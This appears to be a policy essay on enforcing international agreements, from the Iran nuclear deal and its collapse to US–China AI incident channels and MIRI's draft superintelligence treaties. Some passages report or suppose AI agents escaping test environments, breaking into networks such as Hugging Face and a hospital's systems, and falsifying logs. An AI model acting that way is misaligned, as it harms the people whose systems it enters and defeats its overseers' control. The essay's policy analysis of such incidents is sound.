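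Snapback was no use to Iran against the United States. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, but if it took the complaint to the Security Council, the only automatic result would be sanctions on Iran. Snapback also covered only UN sanctions, and the sanctions that hurt Iran most were American. The United States restored these and threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran. Large European companies left Iran, and a payments channel that European governments set up to get around the sanctions was used for only one transaction.

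Iran also sued the United States in the International Court of Justice under their 1955 treaty of friendship, as Nicaragua had done under its own. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States not to obstruct trade in food, medicine and parts needed for aircraft safety. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

Under the deal, Iran's only remedy was to reduce its own compliance. It waited a year and then did so in stages, arguing that the text entitled it to stop performing its commitments if sanctions returned. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on the size and enrichment level of its uranium stock. In 2021 it ended the extra inspections and enriched uranium to 20 per cent, then to 60 per cent.

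| Date | Highest enrichment level | Stock of enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015, before the limits applied | 5% (20% until January 2014) | About 10,000 kg of uranium gas |
| May 2018, when the United States left | 3.67% | About 124 kg of uranium |
| June 2025, just before the strikes | 60% | About 9,900 kg of uranium, including 440.9 kg at 60% |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. By 2024 their estimate was one or two weeks. Building a working weapon would take longer.

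Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, an online handbook, notes that they were widely reported to be trying to save the deal. The parties soon extended the discussions, then extended them indefinitely on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

That August the United States tried to use snapback. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that Resolution 2231 gave it a permanent right to do so by listing it as a participant, and that leaving what it called a non-binding political arrangement could not affect that right. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, the Council's presidents took no action, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. Although snapback needed no vote in its favour, other governments had to accept that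 a state had validly started it.

The threat of snapback did not stop Iran from enriching more and more uranium for six years. One reason is that snapback restored every UN sanction at once, and Iran had warned that it would then stop keeping its commitments. The Europeans were therefore unwilling to use it over a small breach, and Iran moved in steps that each looked too small to justify ending the deal. The American withdrawal had also weakened the threat, because American sanctions had already taken away most of what Iran had gained from the deal, so it had much less to lose from UN sanctions.

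A realist would say that the strongest party left when the deal no longer suited it, and that no clause could have stopped it. That fits, but the withdrawal followed the election of a president who judged the same bargain differently, not a change in the balance of power between 2015 and 2018. An institutionalist would note that Iran kept to the limits while it was receiving the benefits, and for another year while it hoped the Europeans could replace those benefits. The deal was close to self-enforcing for Iran, but the United States could leave with little immediate harm to itself.

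### The strikes of June 2025

In March 2025 Trump, now in his second term, wrote to Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing a new agreement and reportedly setting a two-month deadline. Talks opened in Oman on 12 April. The main obstacle was whether Iran could enrich uranium, which the 2015 deal had allowed. The United States came to demand that Iran end all enrichment, and Iran refused.

UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (2025) reports a warning from Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, that Iran's conduct was already preventing his agency from verifying the country's activities. On 12 June the agency's 35-state Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the inspection agreement it must keep as a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium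 traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). Another round of American–Iranian talks had been due two days later.

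On 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. In *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* (2025), Grossi warned the Security Council that the non-proliferation regime could collapse if the parties did not return to talks. A ceasefire began on 24 June. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks.

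### Snapback after the bombs

The right to use snapback would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council of significant non-performance by Iran. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. In Cairo on 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan for inspections, but the Europeans did not think it was enough.

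On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed in the Council, so nobody had to use a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until April 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the meeting that the Europeans and the United States would bear full responsibility for the consequences (Iran International). The thirty days ran out on the night of 27 September.

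Iran, Russia and China said that snapback had not taken effect. In a joint letter quoted by Rudaw, they called the European attempt "legally and procedurally invalid". Another letter, circulated by the United Nations (2025), argued that snapback had to begin with a complaint under the deal's own dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had made that complaint in January 2020. Iran also argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain by failing to deliver the promised trade. The text does not settle whether discussion of the complaint, which the parties had extended indefinitely, still counted more than five years later, and no court has ruled on the question.

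After 18 October, Russia and China added another argument. China told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired on that date and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, according to *Non-proliferation*, the UN transcript of the meeting. Under its terms, the resolution would not expire then if the old sanctions had returned, so this argument depends on the earlier one. The EU restored its sanctions, while Russia and China refuse to recognise the UN measures. The reversed vote prevented them from blocking the sanctions in the Council, but they could still decline to apply them.

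Inspections partly resumed for a few months. The new Iranian law gave the Supreme National Security Council control over access (Iran International). Inspectors returned but could not enter the three bombed plants (Massoud, 2025). By 19 November they had inspected many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The next day the agency's board demanded information about the uranium and the bombed sites, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

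### War and talks in 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026. They were still negotiating when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, killing Khamenei and other senior officials. Trump's stated aims included overthrowing the government as well as preventing a nuclear weapon, so the war was more than an attempt to enforce nuclear limits. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases, attacked Gulf states and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supply.

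A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. That month Grossi said the 2015 deal could not be the basis for a new one, according to UN Geneva's *2015 nuclear deal 'no basis' for any new agreement with Iran* (2026). In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war and gave themselves sixty days to negotiate a final agreement.

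The parties disagreed about the memorandum's meaning almost at once. Grossi said that it gave his inspectors access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in (The Express Tribune, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Yang's *As 60-day deadline for peace deal expires, US, Iran further apart* (2026) also attributes a new dispute over the Strait of Hormuz to ambiguous wording. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and the 60-day deadline for a peace deal expired on 17 August.

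On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to three, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. The referral probably won't lead to new sanctions, because snapback could be used only once and any further UN penalty would need an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

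By mid-November the United States and Iran were in a stalemate, each acting as if time were on its side (Nakhoul and Irish, *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, 2026). Trump has since said he is inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if there is no agreement (Yeni Şafak, *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*). On 1 December Qatar, one of the mediators, said it was still trying to revive negotiations (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

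### How much the strikes delayed Iran

Early estimates of how long the strikes of June 2025 had delayed Iran's nuclear program differed widely. A leaked assessment by the American Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, which the White House rejected. A week later the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

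These estimates partly measure different things. Rebuilding halls with thousands of centrifuges would take years. But a government that already has uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs only a small plant to enrich it to 90 per cent, and a small plant is easier to hide. The estimate that matters most for a nuclear weapon therefore depends on what happened to the uranium and on whether Iran has any centrifuges that the bombs missed. The war of 2026 damaged nuclear sites again, and no inspector has been able to check the results.

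By the IAEA's measure, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Straits Times reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg, which would be enough for four or five weapons, remains at one site. The agency is inferring this, because it cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). It also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether the plant holds any nuclear material.

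### The case that the strikes enforced non-proliferation

Supporters of the strikes can point out that written rules had stopped working by 2025. Iran held a large stock of uranium close to weapons grade, which no other country without nuclear weapons was producing. The dispute procedure had been stalled for five years. Inspectors had lost much of their access in 2021 and could not get answers about older sites. The bombs then destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants, which no commission or resolution had closed. In October 2025 Grossi said he saw no sign of substantive work at the bombed sites.

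As far as outsiders know, Iran has still not built a nuclear weapon. Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would "absolutely" go to war again. Vice President JD Vance defended the war's aim, although he had blamed the war for his party's losses in that month's elections (JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026)).

Iran's lack of a bomb is weak evidence that the strikes worked, because it had none before them. American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that they did not believe Iran was building one. The strikes may have prevented a bomb if Iran's leaders were about to start building one, but if they were using the uranium mainly to bargain for sanctions relief, the strikes delayed a bomb they had not decided to build.

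### The case that the strikes destroyed verification

Before the strikes, inspectors regularly visited Iran's declared enrichment plants, and the IAEA could estimate the most dangerous part of the uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram. By June 2026 the agency was reporting that it could not carry out its safeguards responsibilities in Iran at all, according to Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that September, but no other facility. In November the agency said that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared uranium out of a weapons programme, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

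The timing suggests that the attacks were the main reason inspectors lost access. Access to the declared plants ended when the bombing began in June 2025. It returned at many undamaged sites during the lull that autumn, then almost disappeared in 2026. In July, DiCarlo told the Security Council that the IAEA had reported no inspections on the ground under the safeguards agreement (*USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*, 2026). Supporters of the strikes reply that Iran shut the inspectors out and could readmit them at any time. Grossi also describes access as Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's poor cooperation before the war explains the gaps in what inspectors knew in early 2025, but not why they then lost access to nearly everything.

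Iran also has a practical reason to keep inspectors out, because telling them where its uranium is may also tell the United States and Israel where to bomb. According to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*, Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces public threats of further attacks. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and safety, and Iran has now experienced the danger directly. Iran may also be using this argument as an excuse to hide material, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without inspections.

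In the repeated game, the strikes had opposite effects on q, Iran's chance of finishing a weapon before anyone could respond. Destroying plants lowered q, but the strikes also increased k, the time it would take others to notice a secret effort, which raises q. Nobody can say which effect is larger without knowing where the uranium is. It would help the supporters' case if inspectors eventually found the whole stock buried and untouched, and the critics' case if they found a working enrichment plant that satellites had missed.

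The attacks also made it harder to negotiate a replacement for the 2015 deal. A threat of force persuades a government to make concessions only if it expects them to prevent the attack. Assad could expect that in 2013, but Iran has less reason to, because it was negotiating both times bombing began. Araghchi asks what the point of an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed, according to Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'*. Washington worries that Iran would break an agreement, and wants written guarantees that Iran will give up its enriched uranium and not enrich again.

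Both sides face Fearon's commitment problem. If Iran gives up the uranium first, it loses its main bargaining chip and still has no protection against another attack. If the United States lifts its blockade and sanctions first, Iran may keep the uranium. They could exchange these concessions in small steps, with inspectors confirming each one, but Iran would have to let the inspectors in.

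## Existing AI agreements and the US–China incident channel

No international agreement on AI has numerical limits, inspectors, deadlines for complaints or a penalty that a violator's allies cannot veto, all of which the Iran deal had. The closest thing to a binding treaty is a European human rights convention, which leaves disputes to negotiation. The United States and China have agreed only to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, without saying publicly what counts as an incident.

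### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how powerful an AI system may be.

Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the convention's meaning or application must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They can turn to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the member governments. Article 23 allows the conference to recommend interpretations and help with a "friendly settlement", but it cannot rule against a government, send inspectors or impose a penalty. For information, the conference relies mainly on reports that governments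 write about themselves, the first of which is due within two years of joining.

EU countries apply EU rules to each other in the areas the convention covers, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine a government that ignores its rulings. EU members therefore have a much stronger way to settle AI disputes with each other than the convention offers its other parties.

Article 3 excludes most of the activities that would worry rival powers. A party need not apply the convention to work that protects its national security interests, though that work must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If state B secretly trained a powerful model for its army, state A would have no grounds for complaint under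 the convention.

The EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Israel, signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it had not received these by the end of 2025. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force.

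China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. But the declaration was a political statement with no binding duties and no dispute clause.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

The US and Chinese governments began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks then stopped for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the talks planned for September as the first devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

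Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. That night the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the next day the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise almost the same. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, next "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. They will also establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, called "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

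"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not for artificial superintelligence, the far more capable systems that some campaigners want to ban. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference would matter only if the governments disagreed about which technology the term covers. If one of them later claimed that an accident with an ordinary chatbot was not an "SI incident", the texts would not settle the question.

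They also leave out most of what an official on duty would need to know. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House text does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

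The US–China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said the two chief trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had set it up and already held a first session. Both are powerful and can reach their presidents quickly, but they also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so a dispute over either could interrupt the AI talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies, with any further talks on export controls held separately.

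### The talks in November

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had earlier mentioned protocols for uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. China's public summary did not list the topics in Bessent's speech.

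Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when negotiations would start.

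On television the same day, Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Earlier in the interview, he had said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which covers far more. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break this broader version but perhaps not the one about major operations. No written statement from the talks includes either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer commitment in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

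The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the formal dialogue was to follow on 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) suggested in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Public reports have not made clear whether the dialogue took place or what it produced.

### An AI agent in a hospital network

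Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own by operating other software. The agent gets out of its test environment, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and locks the patient records, so doctors postpone operations. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in the United States but can't tell whether a company, a criminal or an American intelligence agency is responsible.

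A similar incident has already happened between allies. In June 2026 a model belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

In the Chengdu case, the American government could first use the channel to tell China that the agent came from a company's test, which addresses it was using and how to shut it out. That could save the hospital hours of work. But Washington would have to know about the incident first, and even the company responsible may find out late. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI says it found out on 20 July, a week after the attack had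 ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on.

The second use is to help attribute the incident. An American admission would narrow the search, but China would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that attacked the hospital on purpose might also call the attack an accident. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify logs, so even genuine records might not settle the matter.

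A simple calculation shows how much a call could tell China. Suppose Chinese officials at first put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent. Suppose also that Washington always calls after an accident, and that after an attack it makes a false call with probability s. Once the call comes, the chance of an attack is:

0.4s / (0.4s + 0.6)

If s is 1, the chance is still 40 per cent and China has learned nothing from the call. If s is 0.25, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. Washington can make a false call harder by including things an attacker would not want to give up, such as the agent's access keys or an offer to shut down the test while Chinese engineers watch.

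Without good domestic reporting, a channel could make China more suspicious when no call comes. Suppose American companies notice only half of their accidents in time to report them, with s still at 0.25. Silence then raises the chance that an incident was an attack from 40 to 50 per cent. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack if governments don't share criteria for when to give notice and how to respond.

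If China believes the call, the channel can calm the crisis. Chinese leaders would have a reason to wait before retaliating, and they could tell the public that the Americans were helping.

The channel would not help much with the dispute that followed. China might say that the company had been reckless, and the company might reply that the hospital had failed to install a security update. The channel has no neutral official to judge between them, and the agreement provides no money for the hospital. International law makes a state responsible for its own agencies and for private conduct that it directs or controls, which normally would not include a company's failed test. China could argue that the United States had not taken reasonable care to prevent harm from its territory, but governments disagree about how far that duty applies to computer networks.

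Bessent has said that the companies themselves should be liable, and that the Hugging Face attack was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management". The hospital could try to sue in an American court, which would have power over an American company. A lawsuit would be slow, and would work less well if the company were a secretive state contractor.

The channel also could not compel anyone to act. If China wanted the company to delete the model and the United States refused, China would have to use other leverage, such as restricting exports of gallium or germanium, which chipmakers need. If the roles were reversed, the United States could withhold advanced chips. Either country would be using trade to settle a dispute over a hospital, with no agreed limit on retaliation.

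### The record of US–China hotlines

The record of crisis calls between Washington and Beijing is a closer guide to the channel than the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which reporters have compared it to. The two presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and the two defence ministries since 2008.

| Crisis | Attempt to talk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | President Bill Clinton telephoned President Jiang Zemin to apologise | Jiang did not speak to him for about a week |
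| A Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan, April 2001 | The American ambassador telephoned Chinese officials | Nobody answered for hours, and China held the crew for 11 days |
| China feared an American attack, October 2020 and January 2021 | General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng | Li took both calls, and Milley told him that no attack was coming |
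| Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, August 2022 | Regular military talks already existed | China cancelled several of them, and they did not resume until 2024 |
| The United States shot down a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call | China refused |

In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained that hotline calls to China had rung for hours in an empty room. The hotline's failures are probably better known than its successes, because a routine call that prevents a misunderstanding rarely makes the news.

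American officials often blame unanswered calls on the Chinese system, in which a military officer may not dare to speak before the political leadership has decided what to say. Chinese officials have argued that crisis lines would make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, comparing the lines to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. On that view, refusing to answer gives China leverage. Both explanations fit 2001, but in 2022 and 2023 China announced its refusals, which looks more like a deliberate choice than bureaucratic delay.

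China took Milley's calls when it badly wanted to know what the United States intended. In the other cases, the United States had done something that angered China, and answering might have looked weak. After an incident at a Chinese hospital, China might or might not answer. Officials would want help stopping the agent, but if they thought the attack was deliberate, they might refuse to talk to the people they blamed. Even a delay of several hours might be too long, since an agent could spread to other hospitals before anyone answered.

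Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue instead of a crisis line. They draw on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from both countries discuss safety at sea and in the air, and argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the newsletter logogram, also favours frequent routine exchanges, and proposes a voluntary channel that leaves attacks by governments to other channels. That would protect it from some political quarrels, but nobody would know at the start of the hospital incident whether it was an attack by a government.

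The maritime agreement is a mixed precedent. It had existed for three years when the aircraft collided in 2001, and China cancelled its meetings, along with others, in 2022. But both governments returned to it each time, which suggests they found it useful.

The embassy bombing shows how the two countries can settle compensation without a court. After months of separate negotiations, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the damaged building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic property. After the 2001 collision, China asked for about $1 million for its costs and rejected an American offer of $34,567. The United States had admitted bombing the embassy by mistake, but the two sides never agreed on who had caused the collision. In the hospital case too, a settlement would be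 much easier if the American government accepted early that the agent came from an American company.

### The limit of present relations, or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has reason to avoid anything that might slow it down. This is essentially the realist worry about relative gains. He still thinks talks could help the two governments understand the risks.

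Others expect the channel to be useful. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November but said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal for now is for each government to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition and distrust.

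A channel can be the most that is possible now and still make a later agreement easier, so these views are closer than they seem. The disagreement is over whether talking builds enough trust to change what either side will accept. The Geneva talks of 2024 count against the optimists, since no second round followed for over two years. The cyber agreement of September 2015 gives them somewhat more support. In that case, the United States and China also set up a dialogue and a hotline, and promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen, but that the decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement. China had also signed under an American threat of sanctions. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China was breaking the promise.

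Recent events have tested the new channel only slightly. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the leaders still met and promised more cooperation on AI. An incident during a trade war or a crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test. The optimists' case would be stronger if the two governments published a threshold for alerts, named the offices that would answer and held regular test calls, because each of these steps would require little of them and be easy to check.

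### The politics of slowing down

Pressure for a wider agreement grew in September 2026, partly from AI companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for companies to coordinate the speed of development and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing, and both briefed the UN Security Council later that month.

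Trump did not want to slow AI development, and before the summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He added that this was China's position too, though Xi spoke in Washington about keeping AI under human control. Bessent put the responsibility on the companies, saying they could slow down whenever they wanted. Amodei had asked for coordination because a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind the others.

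The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to have a central role, and its foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

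Trump changed his tone in November when he spoke of "joint guardrails", after technology outages in the United States and midterm elections in which voters from both parties opposed unrestricted building of data centres. He still rejects what he calls "globalist regulation", and Bessent said on the day of the announcement that American companies must keep their lead over China. An agreement between two governments might still suit Trump, because it would not create an international body with authority over American companies. But if the guardrails limited what those companies could build, each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, and neither has publicly offered to let inspectors into its data centres.

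## Draft treaties to halt superintelligence

Two draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, would require the United States and China to open their data centres to inspectors. MIRI's leaders expect artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued this in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the book's website, where its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a revised draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and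 colleagues, 2025). The team accepts that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

The book draft and the November draft set the same core limits. Both ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require developers to report runs above 10^22 in advance. They also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s to be in a monitored facility. An H100 working at half its rated speed does about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would take about four years to reach the 10^24 limit, while a data centre with 100,000 would take less than six hours.

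The drafts differ mainly in who makes the decisions:

| | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, which can admit others |
| Vote to approve a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
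| Details of declared runs | The agency keeps them secret unless it finds a violation | The technical body passes them to the United States and China |
| Amendments | Any party can block one | The council can adopt one for everybody |

The November draft would deal better with the four merged runs in the opening example. Both drafts define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Averaging the parameters of four finished models probably doesn't count, so state B's argument about the wording might still succeed. But the November draft allows only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 operations. An American and a Chinese inspector would have had to approve each of the four runs, so the argument would take place before the training instead of after it.

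### Evidence and inspections under Article X

Article X covers three sources of evidence: the parties' own intelligence services, informants and challenge inspections. Like the ABM Treaty, it forbids parties to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. But the drafts' definition of those means includes "cyber" capabilities as well as satellites, so a company that protects its servers against American hackers may be blocking American verification. The article protects only monitoring that is consistent with international law, and governments disagree about which kinds of hacking the law allows. An agreement would need to distinguish ordinary computer security from concealment, much as the consultative commission had to decide which covers over missile silos were acceptable.

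Informants would get more protection than under any of the arms-control treaties described so far. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten them or their families, and would have to offer them asylum and safe travel. Secrecy contracts that forbid informants to report would be void. These rules would help most once an informant had left the country, because a government willing to run a secret project would probably be willing to arrest someone for exposing it. Scher and colleagues also considered rewards, but warned that other states might see them as payments to citizens for betraying their countries.

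The host must grant access within 24 hours of the council calling a challenge inspection. During that time, another party's officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard to remove racks of chips but would not stop someone copying a model to another site over the network. Copying a 200-gigabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection takes less than three minutes. This matters less at an undeclared site, because the chips alone would prove a breach. Inspectors would need to know what the chips had been computing only if the site was declared, and they would already have continuous access there.

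The drafts model these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. Under the drafts, an inspection goes ahead only if the council approves it, and the accused government may vote. Both the accuser and the accused must also approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of people the parties had already accepted, but a government could make its list useless by rejecting nearly everyone.

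### One accusation under both drafts

Suppose state A sends state B a complaint at noon on a Monday, with copies to the council and the head of the agency. Under Article XI, B must acknowledge it within 36 hours, by the end of Tuesday, and explain itself within five days, by noon on Saturday. If A is not satisfied, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection. If the council approves one immediately, B must admit the inspectors by noon on Sunday.

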